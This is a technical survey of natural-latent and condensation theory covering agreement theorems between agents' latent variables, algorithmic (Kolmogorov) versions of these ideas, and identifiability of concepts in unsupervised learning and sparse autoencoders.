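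Suppose a latent Λ satisfies redundancy over two observables, so that Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), and another latent M satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that Λ must then be a function of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of M, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ, Λ is independent of itself given M, which means it can take only one value for each value of M.

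A natural latent satisfies redundancy, so every latent that satisfies mediation determines it. If Alice's latent is the topic, Bob's may be a copy of the first word, a copy of all three words, or the topic with an unrelated coin flip, and in each case he can work out Alice's latent from his own. Alice may not be able to work out Bob's latent from hers, since she can't tell from the topic whether his first word is "cat" or "dog". She can if Bob's latent is also natural.

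The argument also works when the conditions hold only approximately:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

The first term is the mediation error of M, and the other two are the redundancy errors of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with their example of two runs of a thousand flips of a coin whose bias can be anything between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the side that comes up more often in the first run, and let M be the bias. The only nonzero error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain given the second run. Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12 bits, while adding the separate errors gives 0.058. The true uncertainty about Λ given the bias is about 0.041 bits, not far below the 0.058.

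Wentworth and Lorell also show that the natural latent conditions are necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. She knows only that Bob's latent satisfies mediation. A copy of X₁ always satisfies mediation, and so does a copy of X₂, so Bob's latent could be either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

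The conditions are necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, but two particular agents may understand each other perfectly without them. For example, if both explain single coin flips by the coin's bias, their latents match, even though the bias is not natural over single flips. But Alice can't be sure that Bob didn't use a copy of the first flip instead. If real agents never choose such latents, perhaps because they have limited memory, weaker conditions could be sufficient for the guarantee.

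With three or more observables, the condition on Alice's latent is weaker. Bob can always use all the observables except one as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable when any one observable is missing, which is the weak form of redundancy. In the exact case, this condition is also sufficient. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, which satisfies mediation, the observables vary independently. Alice's latent can't vary with any one observable, because she can compute it from the others, so it doesn't vary at all.

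Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to keep their concepts usable when theories change. Suppose physicists use the temperature shared by two distant parts of a gas to make predictions about both, and a later theory describes the gas in different terms. If the new theory makes the same predictions about both parts, and its latents explain all the dependence between them, its users can still compute the temperature. People could also communicate by attaching words to natural latents, although they would still have to find out which latent each word refers to.

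Even if Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate into Bob's variables, Bob may not have a separate variable for it. He might only have a copy of the whole text, which also determines the topic. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that some systems will plausibly represent natural latents, but they haven't proved it. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

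### Matching whole systems of latents

Condensation compares systems whose latents have many different scopes. Y(≥B) denotes the latent of scope B together with all latents of larger scope. If Y and Z are perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every scope B, Y(≥B) and Z(≥B) are functions of each other.

We can prove this by applying the translation theorem repeatedly. Let Y be Alice's system and Z be Bob's, and take the scope {1, 2}. In Bob's system, the latents that contribute to X₁ together determine X₁, and those that contribute to X₂ together determine X₂. In a perfect condensation, these two groups are independent given the latents they share, which are Z(≥{1, 2}), so Z(≥{1, 2}) satisfies mediation between X₁ and X₂. In Alice's system, X₁ and X₂ each determine every latent in Y(≥{1, 2}), so Y(≥{1, 2}) satisfies redundancy. By the theorem, Y(≥{1, 2}) is therefore a function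 of Z(≥{1, 2}).

To extend the scope to {1, 2, 3}, we treat Z(≥{1, 2}) as one source of information about Alice's latents and X₃ as another, and apply the theorem again. For a scope with only one observable, we can reconstruct the observable from Bob's latents, and the observable determines Alice's latents. Swapping Alice and Bob gives the result in the other direction.

*Elementary Condensation* calls this agreement cumulative, because the information at and above each scope matches even when the agents distribute it differently among the levels. Single latents need not match at all. In the three-word example, suppose both agents file the topic at all three words and one further bit at each word, but choose that bit differently:

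| Word | Topic | Alice's bit | Bob's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | animals | 0 | 0 |
| dog | animals | 1 | 1 |
| hammer | tools | 0 | 1 |
| saw | tools | 1 | 0 |

Both systems are perfect condensations. Alice's bit groups "cat" with "hammer", while Bob's groups "cat" with "saw". The two bits are independent, but given the topic, each determines the other.

The same freedom affects latents that look more like ordinary concepts. In the two-page example, Alice can file the second page's language at words 2 and 3. Bob can instead file a hybrid there, with one value for English animals and French tools and another for French animals and English tools. His condensation is also perfect, since the topic and the hybrid together determine the language. The theorem guarantees that the agents share the topic and the combination of topic and language, but not that both have the concept "French".

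More observations can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the second page also has its number written out as "two" or "deux". This fourth observable reveals the language but nothing about the topic. The language now has the scope {2, 3, 4}, while the topic still has the scope {1, 2, 3}, so neither scope contains the other. A latent of scope {2, 3, 4} in a perfect condensation must be a function of this number word, which rules out the hybrid. Both agents then have the language as a separate concept because they have seen it vary apart from the topic.

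### Agreement between imperfect systems

When the scores aren't perfect, two agents may also store the same information at slightly different scopes. Suppose Alice stores the topic in a latent for all three words, while Bob stores it in a latent for words 2 and 3 only and keeps another copy in word 1's latent. Bob has nothing at the scope {1, 2, 3}, so comparing only that scope leaves Alice's topic completely unknown, even though Bob's latent for {2, 3} contains it.

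Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem*, which he proved in his 2025 paper on condensation, limits how uncertain one of Alice's latents, or a group of them, can be given a chosen collection of Bob's latents. The collection can extend beyond the scope in question to include information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

The proof follows the same steps as the perfect case. Choose several sets of observables, which we can call patches. For each patch, find all of Bob's latents that contribute to it, and keep only those that contribute to every patch. The uncertainty that these leave about Alice's latent is at most the sum of two kinds of error:

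- the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after observing each patch by itself
- for each patch after the first, the dependence between Bob's latents for that patch and those he shares across all earlier patches, given the latents in both groups.

With word 2 and word 3 as the patches, both kinds of error are zero, and Bob's latent for {2, 3} gives the topic exactly. Adding word 1 as a third patch would remove that latent from the collection. The second kind of error would then be 1 bit, because Bob has stored the topic twice, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. Using more patches matches scopes more precisely, but each patch adds error terms.

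### Almost perfect condensation

Such a general theorem doesn't tell an agent which models will give good bounds. In 2026, Eisenstat proposed a set of conditions, *almost perfect condensation*, that should make the errors small. They depend on a maximum number of latents m, a number of observables k and an error of ε bits:

- *Size.* The model has at most m latents.
- *Reconstruction.* Any set of observables that includes more than k members of a latent's scope leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about that latent and those of larger scope.
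- *Markov.* Take two groups of latents such that each group includes, along with any latent, all those of larger scope. Given the latents that belong to both groups, the groups share at most ε bits.

The model is also *well separated* if, for any two scopes that aren't both single observables, at least one contains more than k observables that the other lacks.

An agent observes a hundred flips of a coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8. Its model has 101 latents, which are the bias, whose scope is all hundred flips, and each flip, whose scope is only itself. Any ten flips leave only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so reconstruction holds with k = 9 and ε = 0.07. The flips are independent given the bias, so the Markov condition holds exactly. The model is well separated because the scope of the bias contains 99 flips that the scope of any single flip lacks. These conditions therefore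 allow a latent that no single observation reveals, and the agent does not have to group the flips into batches first.

Eisenstat expects three consequences. If two almost perfect condensations of the same observables are both well separated, their latents should correspond one to one, and each should nearly determine its partner. If only one is well separated, the other's latents should fall into groups that correspond to the latents of the well-separated one. If neither is, a small set of latents from either condensation should still determine any given latent of the other. He says he can prove theorems like these, but he has not published exact statements or proofs.

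The one-to-one correspondence seems to need a further condition. Suppose Alice assigns a second copy of the bias to the first fifty flips. All four conditions still hold, because the copy adds no information to the original and its scope differs from the others by at least 49 flips. Bob's model has only one copy, so nothing in it corresponds to Alice's second. Work on the string version of the theory includes a similar suspicion, that every latent must be required to be necessary. It contains sketches of arguments for two particular arrangements of latents, but not for the general case.

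If the conditioned score exceeds the joint entropy by at most ε for every question, then reconstruction holds with k = 0 and the Markov condition holds with the same ε. The converse is false. In the example of the hundred flips, filing the bias satisfies the conditions, but the score for a single flip is then well above its entropy. The Markov condition does limit the excess to at most (2m − 1)ε bits when a question's observables leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about each latent involved, taken together with the latents of larger scope.

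Eisenstat's example is the bag of biased dice. Each die's bias is a latent whose scope contains all the sums that include the die, and each sum is also a latent on its own. This is an almost perfect condensation if there are enough sums and they mix the dice well.

A version with coins shows why the mixing matters. Suppose each of ten coins has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and each observable is the number of heads from flipping two of them. If an agent only ever sees the first coin paired with the second, and their biases differ, it can never tell which coin favours heads. Even after unlimited flips, this leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the first coin. If the agent also sees the first coin paired with each of the other eight, it can fail to identify that coin's bias only when all nine partners have the opposite one, which reduces the average uncertainty to 1/512 of a bit.

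### Where counting observables fails

The reconstruction condition depends on how many members of a scope the agent has seen, not on where they are. Suppose a latent describes the rough shape of a region in an image. The agent learns more about that shape from a hundred observed points scattered across the region than from a hundred packed into one corner.

Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with another relation between a scope and a set of observables. In an image, one could require every point of the scope to lie within a certain distance of an observed point. The drawback, he notes, is that the definition doesn't specify where the relation comes from. He would prefer the relation to be approximately unique, since otherwise the agents' agreement also depends on the choice of relation.

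A random walk illustrates what agreement may remain. The walk starts at a fixed position and moves up or down by one at each step with equal probability. The observables are its positions. An agent divides the whole period at some step, then divides each part again until each part is a single step. The latent for each interval is the position at the step where the agent divided it. Given the walk's present position, its past and future are independent, so the Markov condition holds exactly no matter where the agent divides the intervals.

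Suppose the walk has 1,024 steps, and Alice first cuts it at step 512 while Bob first cuts it at step 500. Alice's top latent has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, and about 2.8 bits remain unknown given Bob's top latent. If Bob later cuts at steps 508 and 516, the walk's positions at those two steps leave only about 1.5 bits unknown. No single latent of Bob's corresponds to Alice's, but a few of them together nearly determine it. Eisenstat expects the objectivity theorem to give few-to-one matches like this in general when the scopes aren't well separated, though he asks whether this is the best possible result even for the walk.

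The definition is also too strict for features of medium size. Eisenstat returns to the visual scene with a tree and a branch. To show that Alice's description of the tree can be recovered without Bob's description of the branch, we have to infer the tree from points outside the branch.

Suppose the tree covers 1,000 observed points, and the agent needs more than 700 of them to infer its shape. If a twig covers 20 of those points, the remaining 980 are enough, but if a large limb covers 400, the remaining 600 are too few. The tree and the limb are then not well separated either, because the same number k sets both how many points an agent needs and how far apart the scopes must be. Yet a person looking at the scene can easily distinguish the tree from the limb.

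Physicists face a harder version of this problem in the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Near the critical temperature, large regions of aligned spins contain islands of opposite spins, which contain smaller islands. No gap in size separates the large features from the small ones, so there is no clear place to divide the latents. Physicists still describe such systems with averages over blocks of spins. Eisenstat asks what the objectivity theorem could establish about two different ways of choosing those averages.

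### From one theory to the other

Gillen and Chiang worked out in 2026 how to convert a natural latent into a condensation and vice versa. To get a condensation from a natural latent, one assigns the latent to the set of all observables and each complete observable to itself. If both errors of the natural latent are at most ε, the condensation's score exceeds the joint entropy by at most 2ε for every question.

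In the other direction, suppose a condensation's score exceeds the joint entropy by at most ε for every question. Gillen and Chiang show that, for any set S of observables, the bundle of all latents that contribute to at least two of them is a natural latent over S in the weak sense. The bundle's mediation error is at most ε, and if any one observable in S is missing, the others leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about the bundle.

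In the two-page example, the bundle for all three words contains the topic and the second page's language. The agent can recover both after losing any one word, because at least one word from the second page remains. For words 1 and 2, the bundle contains only the topic. A single condensation thus provides a weak natural latent for every set of observables, even though the three words have no exact strong natural latent.

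Gillen and Chiang also give a condition under which a condensation yields a strong natural latent. Each observable in S leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latents whose scope includes all of S. If these latents leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about the whole bundle, their mediation error is at most ε + nδ, where n is the number of observables in S. When δ is small, nearly everything the observables share is common to all of them. For the three words on two pages, δ is 1 bit, because the topic doesn't reveal the language that only words 2 and 3 share.

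The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the one for perfect condensations. If two agents each assign an exact natural latent to the full set of observables, no latent has a larger scope, so cumulative agreement at that scope means the two latents determine each other. For systems with several levels, condensation covers more cases but gives a weaker guarantee about each individual concept.

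### What agreement shows about the world

Wentworth thinks agents form the same latent variables because of how the world is structured. He argues that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise all the information anyone can use to predict its motion after a fairly short time. This is a fact about the gas, so it should hold equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case using a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose that over some period one part of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest loses all information about its starting value. Then the part that persists is an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the final state.

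In *Condensation*, Demski says that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without supposing that there is one correct way to represent things. Demski objects that the mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. But which set is correct depends on the choice of observables. When Bob asked only about the second page, he was right to treat topic and language as one latent, and Alice was right to separate them. Gillen and Chiang likewise say that "intersubjective" describes the concepts that condensation finds more precisely than "objective" does.

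The theorems don't settle which of these views is right, because their premises concern only the agents' probabilities. Two astrologers, for example, might both expect people born under the same star sign to have similar temperaments. If they make the same predictions about the same people, their latents for a sign's character may satisfy every condition above and match perfectly, even though their shared model is false. Concluding that a shared latent reflects the world also requires evidence that the shared predictions are accurate.

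A different objection is that even accurate predictions depend on the scale at which an observer works and the instruments it uses. On this view, the mathematics of natural latents is sound, but the important features of reality may not satisfy its conditions for every observer. Even in thermodynamics, someone has to decide which small differences between states of a gas to ignore.

The gas is a good test of this objection. If its particles obey deterministic laws, its exact state now fixes its exact state an hour from now. For an observer who could record every particle perfectly, the natural latent between the two would be the entire state, and energy would be only a small part of it. Wentworth's claim therefore depends on observers having limited precision, though it doesn't depend much on how limited. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so each extra digit of precision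 extends useful prediction by only a roughly fixed amount of time. Eventually, observers with very different instruments could predict only the same few conserved quantities. This is a strong argument that they would agree about the energy of an isolated gas, but nobody has given a comparable one for concepts such as "dog" or "French".

Critics also point out that physical theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. For example, the limits that connect classical and quantum mechanics can involve abrupt changes in what exists according to the theories. This is less of a problem for the translation theorem than it may seem, because one theory's latents don't have to turn gradually into another's. The new theory has to make at least approximately the same predictions about the old observables and explain the dependence between them. The guarantee fails if the new theory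 no longer includes those observables.

Wentworth and Lorell cite human language and similarities between separately trained neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. The networks are weak evidence about observers in general because they learn mostly from photographs and text that people made, at scales that people find interesting. Combining many such collections gives a broader sample, but people still chose what to measure and record. Similarities between networks also do not directly test condensation's account of agreement. *Elementary Condensation* applies the conditioned score to features from language models, but does not test whether two models with good scores contain the same information at the same scopes.

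## Latent descriptions of a single data set

Entropy, mutual information and the condensation scores are all averages over a probability distribution, so Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation* starts with a given distribution over the observations. But an agent has only one history, and a single photograph or diary doesn't come with probabilities for the others that might have existed instead.

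The agent could take a distribution from its prior, but its concepts would then depend on that prior. It could also treat parts of its history as repeated draws from one distribution, though this isn't always natural. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers an experiment that measures many properties of many subjects, and he treats the subjects as different variables rather than repeated draws. He suggests that a version of condensation based on individual strings may suit such data better. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also models an agent's whole experience as one string.

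### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer U print x and stop:

K(x) = min{length of p : U(p) = x}.

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At most one in 1,024 strings of any given length has a complexity more than ten bits below that length.

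The quantities used so far have counterparts based on complexity. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, and the *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y). *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) replaces statistical dependence with algorithmic mutual information to infer causes from similarities between single objects. For example, if two manuscripts contain the same long list of copying errors, a scholar can infer a common source without a probability distribution over manuscripts.

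The measure has two limits. First, it depends on the choice of computer. For any two universal computers, the values of K(x) differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, but this constant may be hundreds of bits. Second, no program can compute K(x) for every x. An agent that finds a short program for its data knows that K is at most that program's length, but in general it can't prove that no shorter program exists.

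The constant makes the measure useless for very short strings. The topic of the three words contains one bit, and changing the computer could change the description length by many times that amount. A string version of the example therefore needs much more shared information. Suppose three long texts use the same invented vocabulary, which takes 10,000 bits to specify. Three separate descriptions would each include the vocabulary, while a joint description would include it once, saving 20,000 bits on any ordinary computer.

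### Structure and noise in one string

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the regularities in a single string from its accidental details. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, describe the set-up, in which a model is a finite set S of strings that contains the data x. One describes x in two parts, first the set and then the position of x within it. The *structure function* gives the shortest possible second part when the first part may use at most k bits:

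hₓ(k) = min{log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ k}.

The data set is a string of 1,000 bits with 700 ones in no particular order. The table gives approximate figures in bits, leaving out the fixed length of the programs.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all strings of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| those with exactly 700 ones | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| those that also match the first 100 bits of x | 98 | 788 | 886 |
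| x alone | 886 | 0 | 886 |

The second model uses 10 bits to remove 124 bits from the position. After that, each extra bit in the model removes only one bit from the position, so it just moves a detail of x from the position to the model. The simplest model with the lowest total therefore contains the share of ones and no accidental detail, which makes it more like a coin's bias than a cheat table.

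Kolmogorov's method rarely finds more than trivial structure, although it looks like a definition of a latent variable for one string. For example, one model of a text x in the invented vocabulary is the set of all texts that use this vocabulary, which takes over 10,000 bits to specify. Another is the set of texts that use any vocabulary of the same size, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits. Locating x in the second set also requires specifying its vocabulary, so the total description lengths are about equal. The method then selects the simpler model, which leaves the vocabulary in the noise.

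Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that every string found in nature has a flat structure function, meaning that a very simple model already achieves nearly the lowest total description length. He proves this for strings that have little information in common with the halting sequence, an infinite list that records which programs eventually stop. Strings with complex structure in Kolmogorov's sense exist, but they contain a lot of information about the halting sequence. The Independence Postulate, an assumption about the physical world, implies that nobody will ever come across one.

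The postulate is plausible, since no computation can create such information. Epstein concludes that two-part descriptions need restrictions on the allowed models, as in the *minimum description length* principle. There, a statistician picks a class of models, then chooses the model in it that gives the shortest total description. This is sensible in statistics, but it brings back the problem that someone has to choose the class.

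*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that the observer has unlimited computing power. Both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories imply that a deterministic process can't increase information, and the paper lists this among several results that conflict with experience. The same difficulty arises with the two primes and their product, which the condensation scores don't distinguish.

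Another solution is to divide the data into several observations. The vocabulary looks like noise in one text, but three texts that share it make it distinguishable from noise, because describing each text requires the vocabulary but not the accidental details of the others. Hu also divides experience into parts, but requires them to form a *determination*, in which a short program can rebuild any missing part from the rest. On the staircase, for example, one can work out the state of either switch or the lamp from the other two. He then prefers divisions that duplicate little description. This criterion alone leaves many divisions equally good, since one can cut a patternless string at any point without duplicating anything. Hu adds a process in which concepts compete to give the shortest description of new experience.

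### A program with a list of strings

Gillen's version of condensation, in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, replaces latent variables with *latent strings*. Each observation consists of some content and a location, such as a pixel's colour and its coordinates. A *top program* prints all the observations and can fetch strings from a list. The fetching method must ensure that removing any string the program doesn't fetch leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. One such method scores every string on the list and returns the highest-scoring one.

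As with the staircase, the score for a set A of observations is the total length of the strings that remain, including the top program, after deleting as many as possible without losing A. The program may print wrong values outside A, because restricting its output to A would take extra instructions, but it must not print two values for one location. Because of the location labels, the program must keep track of which observation it is printing even when most of the list is missing.

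Gillen's example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. He wants one string for the concept "red square", one for each particular square, and a top program that combines them. (He also lists a string for the background colour, but counts it as part of the top program when scoring.) He estimates the scores only informally, so the lengths here are made up for illustration. Suppose the picture is 64 by 64 pixels and the top program takes 200 bits. The concept takes 30 bits, 24 for the colour and 6 for the side length. Each particular square takes 12 bits for its position. In a rival model without the concept, each square's string also contains its colour and size, so it takes 42 bits.

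| Part of the picture | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| one black pixel | 200 | 200 |
| one red pixel | 242 | 242 |
| one whole square | 242 | 242 |
| the whole picture | 254 | 284 |

The concept saves 30 bits on any question about both squares and adds no bits to other questions. The topic had the same effect when the agent recorded it once for all three words. Both models use far more bits than necessary for single pixels. A direct description of one pixel needs only 12 bits for the location, up to 24 for the colour and a short instruction to print them. For a whole square, the same 242 bits are close to the minimum, as are the 254 bits for the whole picture. Listing the colour of each of the picture's 4,096 pixels would take 98,304 bits.

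Deletion also changes what a latent is about. In a probability distribution over pictures where the squares could be anywhere, the position of each square affects every pixel, since any pixel might have been red. The rule that an agent must be able to rebuild each observable would then put every pixel in the scope of both squares. In Gillen's model, the program still prints a black pixel correctly without the squares, so neither square is relevant to that pixel. This fits the ordinary idea that a square is about the region it covers, but it depends on the program printing black by default. If the program printed red unless a string specified otherwise, the black pixels would need strings instead of the red ones.

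### Seventy per cent ones

The model fails on a much simpler example. Suppose the data are 1,000 flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7. The natural arrangement is a top program that contains this probability, plus a separate short string for each flip. Each flip has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, so the flips should take about 881 bits. But a string that distinguishes 1 from 0 takes at least one bit, so the separate strings take 1,000 bits, and knowing the bias doesn't shorten them.

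Demski makes the same point about a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99999, where recording each flip still takes a whole digit. Gillen's deletion rule can avoid this for very lopsided coins, because the top program can print heads everywhere and fetch a string for each exception. A million flips would contain about ten tails, and specifying their positions takes about 200 bits, close to the 180 bits of entropy. This doesn't help with the 70 per cent coin, because specifying the positions of 300 zeros among 1,000 flips would take 3,000 bits.

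The simplest fix is to put flips into groups. A group of a thousand flips with 700 ones takes 886 bits, by the calculation in the structure-function table, and recording the length of the string adds at most 10 more. But answering a question about one flip then requires the whole group's string. Demski calls this a blemish because it brings back compression's incentive to lump things together, which the theory was designed to avoid.

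He prefers to let symbols have different lengths, as they do on paper, where a 1 takes a single stroke. To prevent someone from making every symbol's length nearly zero, he gives each symbol a positive probability, requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and assigns a length of log₂(1/p) bits to a symbol of probability p. For the biased coin, a 1 takes 0.51 bits and a 0 takes 1.74, for an average of 0.88 bits per symbol.

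| Method | Bits for a thousand flips | Average bits for one flip |
|---|---|---|
| one string for each flip | 1,000 | 1 |
| one string for the group | 886 | 886 |
| symbols of variable cost | 881 | 0.88 |

These figures leave out the top program. With variable costs, the total must also include the cost of stating the probabilities. Otherwise the agent could choose a new alphabet for every flip, give whichever symbol comes next a probability near 1, and record anything at almost no cost. Demski says he isn't sure how best to work out this version in full.

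In Eisenstat's proposal, which Gillen reports and describes as possibly unfinished and unpublished, the top latent assigns a probability p to every possible value of the other latents. Each of those latents is then scored as log₂(1/p) instead of by its length. The top latent's own length still counts, and it includes the bits needed to specify the probabilities. For the thousand flips, stating the exact number of ones takes about 10 bits and saves about 119. For twenty flips, it would save only about 2 bits, fewer than the extra instructions would add.

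Gillen regards the proposal as an extension of his own rule that the top program must record the length of each string. Specifying only that a string has five bits amounts to giving each of the 32 possible strings the same probability. Eisenstat's version also allows unequal probabilities. It seems the best of the three repairs, because it keeps the flips separate and counts the bias in the score. Gillen agrees that it is cleaner but finds it harder to use when working out which programs would score well. He also thinks agents seldom need it, since most useful concepts contain more than one bit.

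The theory therefore uses probabilities, although it was meant to work without a given distribution. These probabilities are part of the agent's description of its data, and a bad choice of them makes that description longer.

### Agreement without a shared distribution

The clearest theorem about agreement in this setting, from Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, concerns a single shared string. In their example, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, ideal reasoners that consider every program and favour short ones. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those", and gets what they expected. The puzzle is how the two settled on the same category from one example.

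Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe individual drinks. The theorem has string versions of the two conditions on natural latents:

- *Mediation.* Λ and a set of extra strings, one for each drink, are together nearly the shortest description that rebuilds each xᵢ from Λ and its own extra string.
- *Redundancy.* For each drink taken alone, M and some extra string are nearly the shortest description of xᵢ.

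If Λ satisfies mediation and M satisfies redundancy, then a short program computes M from Λ. Anything that several drinks share must be in Λ, since the description would otherwise repeat it, and M can contain only what every drink shares. When the customer and the bartender each have a string satisfying both conditions, short programs translate each string into the other.

With several kinds of drink, both agents try to divide the drinks into categories so that each category has its own natural latent and drinks in different categories share no information. If such a division exists, it is unique, because two drinks must be in the same category exactly when they share information. This condition is very strict, since beer and wine, for example, share plenty of information, at least about liquids and glasses. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the agents treat such facts as common background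 knowledge.

The proof seems sound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable string exists. A reviewer later complains on the same page that the post contains no rigorous examples, and suggests one: a complex program Λ that always halts, run on long random inputs, should be a natural latent for its outputs. This can't hold for every such program, because if most of Λ consists of instructions that these inputs never trigger, the outputs contain almost no information about those instructions. It does hold when each output contains Λ in full, for example when every xᵢ begins with the same 10,000 random bits and continues with different ones.

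The theorem also requires nearly shortest descriptions, and real agents generally can't tell whether they have one. Two agents could therefore use very different strings, each the best it has found, without contradicting the theorem. If they use different computers, the length of the program needed to simulate one on the other adds to the permitted error.

For whole systems of latent strings, there seem to be only the sketched arguments for two particular arrangements of latents.

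Contributors also disagree about how to count the errors in these proofs. The rule H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X) is exact for entropies, but K(x, y) and K(x) + K(y | x) can differ by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the complexities. A proof that combines Bob's latents one group at a time introduces this error at every step. One contributor proposed defining the conditional complexity as K(x, y) − K(x), which makes the rule exact, and converting to the usual definition only at the end. The reply was that conditional complexity would then no longer be the length of a program that receives x, and that the change might rest on the unstated assumption that the strings were already fully compressed.

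The proposal looks mathematically correct. Up to a constant, K(x, y) − K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given a shortest program for x. This length is never much more than K(y | x), since one can run the program for x to get x, and it falls short of K(y | x) by at most a logarithmic amount, whether or not x is compressed. One can therefore start with ordinary complexities, do the intermediate steps with only constant errors, and add one logarithmic error at the end. The difference hardly matters for latents with thousands of bits, but for a system of many small latents it could determine whether the bound is informative.

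Eisenstat planned to introduce his own account, called *Kolmogorov condensation*, in the second part of his series on research directions. As of early October 2026, only the first part seems to have appeared.

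## Recovering latent variables from data and from trained networks

Statisticians call a latent variable *identified* when the distribution of the observables determines it, apart from harmless changes such as renaming its values. Suppose an agent knows the exact probability of every sequence of flips of a coin and assumes that the coin has one of two biases. The agent must find three unknowns: the two biases and the probability that the coin has the first. Two flips give only two equations, from the probabilities of one head and of two heads, which is why a coin that was sometimes two-headed could match the coin with biases 0.2 and 0.8. A third flip gives a third equation, and the agent can then work out everything except which bias to list first. With three possible biases, there would be five unknowns, and the agent would need five flips.

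The latent variables an agent can recover from data depend on which models it considers. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to a class of models. Each model consists of a probability distribution over concepts and a rule that generates observed features from them. A model is identifiable within a class if every other model in the class that gives the features the same distribution is equivalent to it in some stated sense, such as relabelling. The definition assumes exact distributions, so a method with limited data can still fail to recover an identifiable model. Natural latents avoid the choice of a class by placing conditions on the latent itself, but many sets of observables have no natural latent.

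### Why independence is not enough

Suppose two independent quantities, an object's size and its brightness, determine a picture through some unknown smooth function that an agent could in principle invert. Since the function is unknown, the agent can measure each quantity on any scale it likes. Let A and B be size and brightness on scales that give each a standard normal distribution, and define

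A′ = (A + B)/√2 and B′ = (A − B)/√2.

The joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A′ and B′ are therefore independent standard normal variables too. An agent that uses them can convert them back to A and B, apply the original function and generate the same pictures with the same probabilities. The distribution of the pictures gives no reason to prefer size and brightness to these hybrids, or to the pair produced by any other angle of rotation.

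Another construction makes one latent a copy of an observable. For two observed numbers X₁ and X₂, let L₁ be the fraction of cases in which the first number is at most X₁. Let L₂ be the fraction, among cases with that same first number, in which the second is at most X₂. If the numbers vary continuously, L₁ and L₂ are independent and together determine both observables. But L₁ is only X₁ on a new scale, much like the copy of the first word. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem is general, and Squires and Ravikumar conclude that assuming independent latents and an arbitrary invertible function gives no meaningful guarantee of recovering the latents.

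Requiring the function to be linear helps, because the agent can no longer bend the scales. If each latent has variance 1, the only ambiguity left is a rotation or reflection. Normal latents still allow every rotation, but most others don't. For example, two independent latents with uniform distributions fill a square. After a turn of 45 degrees the square stands on a corner, and an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the new coordinates are dependent. Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one latent is normal, only the order and signs of the latents remain undetermined. (Squires and Ravikumar's version mentions only the order, but reversing a latent's sign also satisfies their assumptions.)

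Under their general theorem, a transformation of the concepts can go undetected only if it keeps the concepts' distribution within the allowed class and an allowed generating rule could compensate for it. The theorem permits noise, as long as all the rules share the same noise and the noise doesn't make different distributions look alike.

The theorem also applies to an idealised *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a neural network's internal activity using a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Suppose each pattern of activity is a weighted sum of at most s feature directions. If any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, the data determine the features up to order and scale. Otherwise, two different combinations of features could produce the same activity.

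Sparse autoencoders used in practice don't enforce this condition, and training runs with different random seeds can produce very different features from the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore defines identifiability as agreement between independent training runs, ignoring the order and sign of the features. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that the runs found the true features, but disagreement means that at least one run failed to find them.

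### What variation adds

Restricting the generating function further can remove the ambiguity. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They state this as a condition on the function's higher derivatives and prove that it lets a learner separate the concepts and recombine them in new ways.

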